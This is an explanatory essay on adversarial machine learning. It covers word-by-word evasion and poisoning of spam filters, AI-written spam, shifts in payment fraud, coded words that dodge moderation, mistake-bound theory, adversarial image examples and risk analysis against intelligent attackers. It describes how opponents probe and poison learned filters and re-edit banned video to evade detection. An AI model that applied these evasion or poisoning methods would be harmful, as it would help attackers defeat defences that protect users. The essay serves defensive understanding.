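### Evasion and poisoning

Later research divides attacks on learned models by when they happen. In evasion, the opponent alters the inputs to a trained model, and in poisoning, the data the model learns from. Researchers have since extended both ideas from spam filters to image classifiers and language models.

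Lowd and Meek soon said it was unrealistic to assume that opponents know everything about a filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, they studied how an opponent could learn enough about a classifier to attack it, and found efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence as naive Bayes does.

A filter that adds up evidence from individual words is vulnerable because an opponent can test each word separately. The opponent can start with a message that the filter only just blocks and send copies of it, each with a different word added. Any word that gets the message classified as legitimate is useful, and testing 10,000 candidate words takes 10,000 messages. If words couldn't be tested separately, the opponent would have to search among combinations of them, and there are more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 20 words from 10,000.

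Poisoning takes advantage of retraining, the defender's main remedy. Graham-Cumming tested a poisoning attack on a filter that automatically learned from every message it classified. He sent it spam messages whose bodies each contained a single random eight-letter word, so that the many meaningless words would dilute the evidence from real spam words. The share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.80 percent to about 97 percent. But getting 101 spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages, or about 3,400 for each, and a defender could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's database.

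Another form of poisoning makes a filter block good mail. Graham-Cumming describes a study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam on which a filter was trained. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in the other. A user who keeps losing good mail may turn the filter off, and the spam would then get through.

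He also reports Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining stopped every type of attack they tested, even when the new training data was poisoned. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat, and that defenders should retrain often and prevent spammers from getting feedback.

### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made variants much easier to write. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how many spammers use these models. They trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and applied them to unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the share of those emails that the detectors flagged gave an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

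According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI generated 51 percent of the spam by April 2025. The share was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Some of the AI-generated spam was the same message reworded, and the researchers think attackers were testing which wordings got past filters and attracted clicks.

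The attackers' tactics had changed much less than their wording. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but put about as much pressure on the reader to act urgently. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. This spam would therefore be far less novel to a filter that recognises a demand for an urgent bank transfer than to one that recognises exact phrases.

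The best spam filters have worked well so far. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested filters on 97,781 spam messages in real time over 16 days in May 2026. The nine commercial products that earned certification caught between 99.385 and 99.988 percent of the spam. The open-source filter Rspamd caught 68.0 percent, and its premium version caught 93.0 percent.

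They also seem to have lasted. One vendor, Bitdefender, caught 99.99 percent of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) and 99.982 percent in the May 2026 test. Both the products and the spam changed over that decade, so the results show that a company can keep up if it keeps updating its filter, not that its 2016 filter would still do well. Half of the companies in the 2026 test chose to keep their results private, and those may include the ones with weaker products.

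The messages that made filtering difficult in 2026 came through legitimate services. One was a false warning, sent by a criminal using the ticketing software Jira, that the recipient's Danish web domain was about to be suspended. It passed the usual checks on the sender's identity because it came from Jira's maker, Atlassian. Another came from a business email account that someone had probably broken into, and it hid its link inside a Word document.

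Virus Bulletin (2025) had already illustrated its December review with a fake ticket notification, and in March Virus Bulletin (2026) showed another, which imitated Jira. The examples are hand-picked and may come from different criminals, but they fit the expected pattern of opponents reusing a method for as long as it works.

A much smaller test had very different results. Researchers at Teesside University tried 63 phishing emails written by a GPT-4 model on three email services. Yahoo blocked 90 percent of them, but Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook 96 percent. Sixty-three messages are too few to rank the services reliably. The difference from the large test may be due more to repetition than to AI, because companies can learn to recognise a real campaign from thousands of copies and the sender's history, which they don't have for a handful of new test messages.

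### Payment fraud: steady rates and changing methods

Banks use learned models to flag suspicious payments, and criminals adapt to them. In an example from *Adversarial classification* (2018), fraudsters who find that a very large payment attracts attention may switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

If the two sides keep adjusting to each other, the methods of fraud might change a lot while the overall loss rate changes little. European statistics broadly fit this. EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's summary of its joint report with the European Central Bank, reports that fraud in the European Economic Area was stable at around 0.002 percent of the value of all payments in 2024, or about €2 in every €100,000.

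The published rate of 0.002 percent is rounded to one significant digit, so the true rate could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025 percent. It could have risen by as much as two thirds without changing the published number. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, an increase of 20 percent.

The change in methods is clearer. Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, meaning customers must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Fraud on card payments was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement doesn't apply. But criminals increasingly manipulate customers into approving fraudulent payments themselves, which authentication can't stop. Customers bore about 85 percent of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024,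 mainly because of scams like these.

The UK shows a similar shift. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported at the time that losses were £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts them at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4 percent, which implies that the industry body has revised the 2024 figure to about £1.23 billion. These totals aren't adjusted for inflation or growth in payments.

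The two main types of fraud moved in opposite directions in 2025. Losses from payments that customers did not authorise fell 5 percent to £703.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Banks stopped 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take this way, up from the 67p that TechRound reported for 2024. Losses from payments that criminals persuaded customers to make rose 19 percent to £576.4 million, close to the £583.2 million that City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* gives for 2021.

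The methods changed even among these scams. Losses to criminals who posed as chief executives or sent false invoices fell to record lows, while losses from investment, romance and shopping scams reached record highs. Two fraud specialists write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that attacks using malware and remote access have declined as criminals turned to manipulating people. They work for companies that sell fraud detection, but the loss figures are consistent with their account.

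Ireland is a partial exception, because fraud there was roughly steady by number of payments but not by value. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), the value of fraud rose by 27 percent in a year, while the number of fraudulent payments rose only slightly and remained at about 1 in 10,000 payments.

We would expect a fairly steady loss rate if banks tighten their controls when losses rise and relax them when honest customers complain, while criminals abandon methods that stop paying. The statistics don't prove this explanation, since changes in the law, police work and shopping habits also affect losses. But they do show that a stable total is poor evidence of stable conditions. A bank that looked only at its overall loss rate could miss a change in the kind of crime its models have to handle.

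### Coded language

Social media users often evade moderation by replacing words they think a filter will catch. On TikTok, users write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex", and some write "corn" for "porn". Email spammers earlier wrote "V1agra" for the same reason. People similarly re-edited the video of the 2019 Christchurch attack to get it past platforms' filters.

A code word has to spread to be useful, because readers need to understand it. Other users copy it from posts that stay up, and each of those posts is evidence that the word still works. But moderators can read the same posts, so the more widely a code word is understood, the easier it is for them to add it to the filter. Once they do, users need a new one. Ordinary words such as "corn" last longer, because blocking them would also remove harmless posts such as recipes.

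Spam senders want the filter to make a mistake, but it is often unclear whether people who use coded language want to cause a mistake or prevent one. Someone who writes "unalive" in a post that encourages suicide benefits when the filter misses it, while someone who uses the word to offer support to a bereaved family may only be keeping the filter from wrongly removing a harmless post. Only the first is an opponent in the strict sense, though both produce new vocabulary through the same trial and imitation.

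Evasion is also harder to measure here than in email. A platform can count the posts it removes, but not the coded posts it misses. A fall in removals could mean that people are posting harmful material less often or that they have found better codes.

### What happens to a model that nobody updates

One way to measure how much opponents matter is to freeze a fraud or malware classifier and record its errors over the following months. Some of the added errors would come from drift rather than opponents, because honest customers buy new things and legitimate programs change between versions.

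False alarms can help separate drift from opponents' adaptation. Honest customers don't alter their payments to fool a bank's model, so if a frozen model flags more and more of those payments, the cause is mostly drift. An increase in missed fraud is harder to interpret, because drift, opponents or both could cause it.

Dalvi and colleagues made a rough comparison between drift that no opponent had caused and changes made by a simulated spammer. They imitated drift with two collections of email instead of tracking email over months. They trained filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a second collection, in which the legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection itself. When the simulated spammer added words, the ordinary filter went from missing 94 of 481 spam messages to missing them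 all.

Almost none of the damage in that experiment came from drift. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the spammer knew the filter perfectly and the two collections may have been fairly similar. A pandemic that changed everyone's shopping within a month could harm a frozen fraud model far more than the switch from linguistics to job advertisements harmed the spam filter.

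Strong customer authentication, a rule rather than a learned model, has stayed largely the same since it came into force in 2020, while opponents have changed their tactics. The European Banking Authority says it remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed to stop. But it now covers a smaller share of fraud, because criminals focus more on types it was never meant to catch. A test that used only the frauds of 2020 would show almost no decline.

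## What changes when an opponent chooses the inputs

Criminals got around strong customer authentication by moving to frauds it didn't cover, so it still scored well on the old ones. An opponent can do much more damage than that while a model's score stays excellent, even if nothing in the world changes. The same model can be wrong on one in 2,000 inputs drawn at random and on every input an opponent chooses.

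A model's error set is all the inputs it gets wrong, however rare. Average-case error is how often randomly drawn inputs fall in that set. Worst-case error is how badly the model does on the input an opponent would pick. Shrinking the error set lowers average-case error but may not lower worst-case error, because an opponent needs only one remaining input that they can find and use.

### A cutoff on a line

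Suppose a sensor gives readings between 0 and 1, which are safe below some fixed cutoff and unsafe above it. A learner that doesn't know the cutoff sees example readings labeled safe or unsafe, and sets its own cutoff midway between the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one. Its error set is the strip between its own cutoff and the true one.

If *n* examples arrive at random, spread evenly over the line, the distance from the cutoff to the nearest example on each side roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*n*. The learner cuts midway between these two examples, so its cut is off by half the difference between the two distances. That difference also has an average size of about 1/*n*, so the expected error is about 1/(2*n*), or 0.05 percent after 1,000 examples. If the learner keeps updating, it will make only three or four mistakes between the thousandth random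 example and the millionth.

If an opponent who knows the cutoff chooses the readings, they can pick a point in the strip, which the learner will get wrong. The learner then sees the right answer and moves its cut. This narrows the strip, but the opponent can pick another point inside it. A continuous line always has another point to pick, so the learner can be wrong every time.

Yet each of these mistakes improves the learner. It places its cut in the middle of the gap between the known safe and unsafe examples, so each mistake shrinks the gap by at least half. If the gap starts at 0.002, 20 mistakes in a row shrink it to less than two billionths. The learner would then misclassify fewer than one random reading in a billion, but it would still get the opponent's next reading wrong.

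### At most ten mistakes

If the cutoff can be in only finitely many places, the opponent can force only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The learner can keep a list of those that fit everything it has seen and give the answer that most of them imply. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the cutoffs on the list were wrong too, and it crosses them off. After ten mistakes, at most one cutoff remains, so the learner makes no more mistakes, whatever readings the opponent chooses and however long it continues.

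An opponent can force any learner to make at least ten mistakes. The opponent presents the reading that splits the remaining cutoffs in half and declares the learner's answer wrong, which leaves 512 cutoffs, then 256, and so on. They don't need to choose a cutoff beforehand, as long as one remains that fits all the answers they have given. With *c* possible cutoffs, the best learner makes exactly log₂ *c* mistakes in the worst case, rounded down. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) restates this result from earlier work by Maass and Turán. The endless run of mistakes is an idealisation, because a computer that stores readings in 64 bits can distinguish only about 2⁶⁴ cutoffs, so a learner that halves its list would make at most 64 mistakes.

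The theory of such mistake bounds goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The number of mistakes an opponent can force from even the best possible learner is now called the Littlestone dimension of the set of candidate rules. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, according to *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017).

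The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how hard a set of rules is to learn from random samples. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, which makes them among the easiest rules to learn from random samples. A cutoff can label any single reading safe or unsafe, but it can't label the lower of two readings unsafe and the higher one safe. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses cutoffs on a continuous line as its example of how far apart the VC and Littlestone dimensions can be, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite, which makes them impossible to learn when an opponent chooses the inputs.

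Even the order of the inputs affects how many mistakes a learner makes. Suppose it has to classify 1,000 known readings as safe or unsafe, where all readings above an unknown cutoff are unsafe, and it sees the right answer after each. If it can choose the order, it can start with the lowest reading and answer "safe" until it is wrong once, after which it knows the rest. In random order, it would make three or four mistakes. An opponent who chooses the order can force nine, because 1,000 readings allow 1,001 different cutoffs. For readings on a continuous line, *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) puts the number of mistakes at two if the learner chooses the order and at infinity if an opponent does.

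A low error rate offers no protection against an opponent who can always find the inputs a learner gets wrong, but that opponent can cause only a limited number of mistakes if the learner has few candidate rules and corrects itself. The ten-mistake guarantee holds only if the true cutoff is on the list and doesn't change. The learner must also receive the right answer after every mistake and update before the next input arrives.

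Spam filters rarely meet these conditions. In the earlier example of a filter that took six hours to retrain, one weakness let through 300,000 copies of a message. If the filter had learned from the first copy, it would have made only one mistake. When nobody updates a model, the number of mistakes has no bound, because the opponent can repeat one successful input forever. Poisoning undermines the condition about right answers, since a false label may cause the learner to discard the true rule.

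### The price of preparing for the worst

A learner that makes the fewest mistakes against an opponent may make more mistakes than another learner when the inputs are random. Daga and Ramu found this for rules with two cutoffs, where readings inside an interval are positive and the rest are negative. A natural method is to answer "negative" until the first positive example appears and then search for each end of the interval separately. They proved that the optimal learner sometimes has to answer "positive" before it has seen a positive example, so the natural method is not always the best one against an opponent.

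With 4,095 possible readings, an opponent can force 23 mistakes from the natural learner and 22 from the optimal one. But when Daga and Ramu drew the interval at random and presented the readings in random order, the natural learner averaged 8.04 mistakes over 300 trials and the optimal one 10.96. Which of the two makes fewer mistakes therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. Daga and Ramu tested only one optimal learner, so another might make fewer mistakes on random inputs.

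### Opponents with imperfect aim

Real opponents usually have only partial control over the inputs. A spammer can choose the words of an email but not how a mail server rewrites the headers, and someone who puts a misleading sticker on a road sign can't control the light or the angle from which a car approaches. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies opponents who, in each round, pick a probability distribution from a permitted set rather than the input itself. The input is then drawn at random from that distribution. The opponent has full control over the inputs if the set contains every distribution, and none if it contains only one.

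One well-studied restriction limits how tightly the opponent can concentrate the probability. Suppose no part of the line can become more than 100 times as likely as it would be under an even spread. If the learner's error set is a strip of width 0.0005, the opponent can hit it at most 5 percent of the time. As the learner improves, the strip narrows and the same opponent can cause fewer errors. Cutoffs on a continuous line, which no learner can learn against an opponent who can pick exact points, become learnable again, meaning that the learner's average error tends towards that of the best rule.

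Blanchard and Kpotufe also compare opponents who plan everything in advance with opponents who react to what the learner does. For linear classifiers, they prove that if learning is possible against every planner with a given kind of aim, it is also possible against every opponent who reacts. A single method can succeed in all these learnable cases without knowing how the opponent is restricted.

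I think this result is compatible with the evidence from spam filters, where an attack succeeded with feedback and was useless without it. A real spammer uses feedback to learn what to target, whereas the opponent in the theory already knows which distributions are available and what the candidate rules are. Even where learning is possible in both cases, its speed can differ, which matters a great deal to a company that is losing money in the meantime.

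### Random noise and the nearest error

The error set of a cutoff rule is easy to see, but nobody can draw the error set of an image classifier, which takes thousands of numbers as input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that a model's errors on random noise can indicate the distance to the nearest error an opponent could find.

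A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each of them, with standard deviation *σ*. Let *μ* be the share of noisy copies of an image that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs,

distance to the nearest error = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*),

where Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *μ*.

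The formula follows from the shape of a linear model's error set, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an image across it. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation *σ*, however many numbers the image contains. If the boundary is a distance *d* away, the noise moves the image across it with probability Φ(−*d*/*σ*). Setting this equal to *μ* and solving for *d* gives the formula.

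Suppose the model errs on 1 percent of noisy copies when *σ* is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. The noise typically has a length of *σ* times the square root of the number of inputs, or 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. A random change of that length leaves the model's answer correct 99 percent of the time, but an opponent who chooses the direction can cause an error with a change less than a twentieth as long.

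The difference comes from the number of dimensions. If an image had only three numbers, the noise would typically have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. With 3,072 numbers, nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the answer, while an opponent changes the image only in directions that do.

Improving the model's average performance moves the nearest error farther away, but very slowly. If the error rate in the same noise fell from 1 percent to one in a million, the distance would only about double, from 0.23 to 0.48.

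#### How closely neural networks follow the formula

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still gives about the right distance. They used several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet, a larger collection. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of the noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly alters an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, to search for the nearest image that the network misclassified.

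Most of the results were close to the prediction for a linear model, though individual images could differed from it considerably. In one CIFAR-10 example, the search found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the predicted distance was 0.081. In an ImageNet example, the two figures were 0.189 and 0.246. When the search allowed any wrong answer instead of one particular wrong answer, it found an error for the same ImageNet image at only 0.024. The true distances could be even shorter, since a search can miss the nearest error.

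The formula had exceptions. The CIFAR-10 network that departed from it most had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on altered images that fool it. Its errors were further away than its performance in noise predicted. A network trained in the same way to read handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without getting better in noise. Average-case error in noise is therefore a useful indicator of worst-case error for many networks, but it can't replace a direct search.

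Another result holds whatever the shape of a model's error set. If a model errs on a share *μ* of noisy copies, with *μ* below one half, then at least half of all the copies are within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It means that making the typical noisy image safe from small, aimed changes requires lowering the error rate in noise. It doesn't prove that every clean image has an error nearby, because it concerns only the noisy copies.

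The same geometry can help a defender. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, and *p* is above one half, no shift in the input shorter than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can change the answer. With *σ* at 0.1 and *p* at 99 percent, that distance is again 0.23. The program can only estimate *p* from a sample, and an opponent may be free to make much larger changes.

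#### Better against opponents, worse in fog

The two kinds of error are closely related, and Ford and colleagues found that training to reduce one partly reduced the other. Training on noisy images made networks moderately harder to fool, and adversarial training made them better on noisy and blurred images.

But both methods made the networks worse in fog and at unusual levels of contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained network was right about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the ordinary network. Fog and poor contrast occur without any opponent. So a defence against small, aimed changes can reduce a model's performance on natural novelty, and someone who tested only for attacks would not notice.

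### Can a defender put a probability on an attack?

A tester can measure how a classifier does in noise, but authorities that protect ports or power grids can't run a few thousand attacks to see what happens. Engineers assess the risk of rare accidents, such as nuclear reactor failures, by estimating how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. The US Department of Homeland Security applied a similar method to terrorism, calculating

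risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended this use of probability. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the estimator knows, and that in this respect there was "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) quote this claim and set out to refute it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

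A forecast can change what an attacker does if the attacker reads it, but it has no effect on an earthquake. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker then chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the experts' judgment of what would work and copies their first choice, even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

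A defender could avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, so Brown and Cox give another example in which the attacker never sees it. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, reducing the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

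On these figures the attacker should choose B, so it seems that the defender should prepare only for B. But suppose the attacker can find out before the attack whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, and the attacker then goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Preparing only for B saves an expected

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

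while splitting the defence saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Brown and Cox accept that the original recommendation can be right. If the attacker's research could move B's chances only to 40 or 80 percent and A's only to 25 or 35 percent, B would remain the better plan whatever the research found, and the defender should prepare for B alone. The table gives the expected number of deaths for three versions of their example. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

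| What the attacker can find out in advance | Deaths if the defender prepares only for B | Deaths if the defender splits the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing, but it limits expected deaths to 144,000 in all three cases. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences by comparing each one's worst result across everything the attacker might know.

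#### Objections and replies

Ezell and Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

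The second answer is logically right, and it refutes the claim that attackers never need different treatment, but it doesn't show how often the difference matters in practice. The first answer is weaker, because a defender who doesn't know what the attacker has learned can still estimate how likely the attacker is to learn it. In the example, suppose the attacker can find out either nothing or whether B would work. Splitting the defence then gives fewer expected deaths if the attacker is more than 62.5 percent likely to find out whether B would work. This ordinary probability calculation gives the right recommendation because it includes the attacker's research.

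Brown and Cox object to assigning a probability directly to the attack without first modelling the attacker's information, which they don't deny analysts can do. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, reached a similar view after applying several methods to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly what an attacker would do, partly because attackers adapt to the defence, and thought that modelling the attacker's decisions helps break that judgment into parts.

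Whether experts can supply good numbers for those parts is a separate problem. Ezell and Collins cited a US military programme for forecasting international crises, which aimed at 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with a 2010 evaluation by O'Brien, which found that simple models could come close to that target largely by repeating the previous period's value. Such a model scores well because most countries at peace stay at peace, but it misses every new outbreak of conflict. The same kind of rule outperformed Google Flu Trends because a flu forecast that is a week late is still nearly right, but it cannot predict the first attack of a new kind.

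### Where to spend a limited budget

The best defence against chance can differ from the best defence against an opponent, even if the defender knows exactly how much damage each site would suffer. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide resources among sites where each unit of spending reduces the damage by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they do most good, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

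Suppose a storm would do 100 units of damage at one port and 80 at another, and is equally likely to hit either. The defender has 20 units to spend, and each unit spent reduces the damage by 3 at the first port or by 2 at the second. Spending everything on the first port reduces the possible damage there to 40 and leaves it at 80 at the second. The average is then 60, the lowest any plan can achieve.

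An opponent would attack the second port and do 80 units of damage. Against an opponent, the defender should spend 12 units on the first port and 8 on the second, so that an attack on either port would do 64 units of damage. The average damage from a storm then rises from 60 to 64, but the most an opponent can do falls from 80 to 64.

A common compromise is to divide the money in proportion to the possible damage. Golany and colleagues point out that this is not the best solution in either case. In this example, it would leave about 67 units of damage at the first port and 62 at the second, slightly worse than the 12–8 plan against both the storm and the opponent.

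The opponent in this problem can see the defences and attack wherever the damage is greatest. If an opponent knows little or can reach only one of the ports, spreading the money may waste some of it. The best division of the money therefore depends on what the opponent can do, as in Brown and Cox's example it depended on what the attacker could find out.

### What a clean test record shows

When inputs arrive by chance, the rule of three can give an upper limit on the failure rate from a record without failures. Some inputs may still cause errors, but a small enough set of them may be acceptable when no opponent is choosing the inputs.

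The same record can be almost worthless against an opponent. The learner that has seen 1,000 random readings and errs on one in 2,000 has a 61 percent chance of passing another 1,000 random tests without a mistake. An opponent who knows the cutoff could still make it fail every time. More tests help only a little. If a linear image classifier made no mistakes on a million noisy copies of an image, with *σ* at 0.1, its error rate would be at most about three in a million. By the formula, the nearest error would then be at least 0.45 away, only a twelfth of the length of the noise added to the copies.

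Tests by people trying to make the model fail are more informative, but they don't give a failure rate. A thousand failed attacks that all use one method are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Random words almost never got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter until he gave the simulated spammer feedback, so a tester who stopped before then might have declared the filter safe. Failed attacks are therefore evidence about opponents with the same knowledge, tools and patience as the testers. A system may also have gone unattacked only because nobody has yet had a reason to attack it.

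Records of real attacks have another weakness, because attackers choose which attacks to attempt. Brown and Cox imagine a history in which attacks of type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 percent. A defender who relied on these rates would be misled into strengthening the defences against A, because skilled attackers had made nearly all the A attacks and unskilled attackers nearly all the B attacks. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and in 10 of their 11 B attacks. Unskilled attackers succeeded in 5 percent of their A attacks and 10 percent of their B attacks. Both groups did better with B, so a defence that pushed them from A to B would roughly double their success rates.

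A single failure can also matter more when an opponent chooses the inputs. A failure that happens by chance once in a million trials may be too rare to matter much, but an opponent who finds it can repeat it until someone corrects the model.

For the learner with 1,024 possible cutoffs, past mistakes are a better sign than a clean record, because it can make at most ten in total. A learner that has made none may still make ten, but after the tenth, no opponent can cause another. The proof of this limit relies on the candidate rules, so the limit holds only while the true rule is one of them and stays the same.

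## Cases that fit neither description cleanly

The comparisons so far have assumed that inputs come either from chance or from an opponent. Many real sources of inputs resemble an opponent in some ways and chance in others. Three questions help to sort them:

- Does the source respond to the model, so that different inputs would arrive if the model had different weaknesses?
- Does it search, by producing variants and keeping the ones that succeed?
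- Does anyone want the model to fail?

All three answers are no for a flooded road and yes for a spammer who tests messages against a filter. Cases with mixed answers can show which question matters most for predicting how often a model will fail.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook, whose detection software did not react. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen wrote for Facebook that such software must be trained on many thousands of examples, and that attacks like this are "thankfully rare". Live-streamed video games also look similar, and thousands of false alarms from them could have hidden a real attack from reviewers.

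The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first viewer report came 12 minutes after it ended, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Up to that point, it belonged to the natural long tail. The gunman presumably wanted the video to stay online, but nothing in Facebook's account suggests that he had tested what its software would miss.

Facebook then stored a digital fingerprint of the video so that its software could recognise copies. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after people posted them. About one in five of the 1.5 million copies it found had therefore got past the software at first. Facebook later said it had taken down 4.5 million attack-related items, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

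The copies included more than 800 visually distinct versions, which Rosen attributes to two groups. A core of users kept uploading versions they had edited to defeat Facebook's detection. Many more people altered the video without meaning to, for example by filming a television with a phone, and websites recut it to attract visitors. Rosen does not say how many versions came from each group.

The software may have affected how far even the accidental versions spread. When software blocks most copies, the ones that stay up are those it can't recognise, and those are the copies other people can find, record and share again. Versions that evaded the software could therefore have spread further than others, even though many of the people sharing them weren't trying to evade it, including some who wanted to denounce the attack.

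Facebook also began matching videos by their sound, because a screen recording changes the picture but may leave the sound intact. Sound matching catches deliberate and accidental edits equally well until someone trying to evade detection changes the sound too.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Robotaxis get stuck in situations that nobody arranged, but some people also stop them on purpose. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) described a TikTok video in which the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that a traffic cone on the hood disables a driverless car. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED attributed dozens of these incidents over a few months to the group. Each car stayed in place until someone removed the cone. The activists were protesting the use of the city as a testing ground.

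A cone hardly ever lands on a car's hood by chance, so the companies couldn't have estimated from their driving records how often it would happen. The number of incidents depended on how many activists went out and how often. The activists wanted the cars to fail and used cones because the cars couldn't handle them. But they had little need to look for other methods once this one worked, and anyone who saw the video could copy it without knowing anything about the software.

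It is less clear that the cars made a mistake, because stopping may be the safest response to an unknown object on the hood. If so, the activists got what they wanted even though the model worked as its designers intended.

Opponents can also produce inputs that occur naturally. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) discuss a frequently studied attack that makes small, carefully computed changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They point out that knocking the sign over is much easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so cars have to handle missing ones anyway. A single improvement could protect against both wind and vandals, but weather records would not show how often vandals will knock signs over.

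### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of animals and objects from public websites and discarded those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, recognised. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a limit on repeats of the same mistake reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 clear ones by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90 percent of the full collection correctly.

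Each photograph in ImageNet-A comes from the natural long tail, since nobody disguised its subject to fool ResNet-50. But the researchers changed how often difficult photographs appear by keeping only those that ResNet-50 badly misread, which made up about 11 percent of the original dragonfly photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored about 2 percent on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90 percent on standard pictures of the same 200 classes.

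Stronger models did much better on ImageNet-A. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to 0.5 percent there, the score expected from random guessing. Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. This is probably because weaker models shared nearly all of ResNet-50's mistakes, while stronger ones avoided some.

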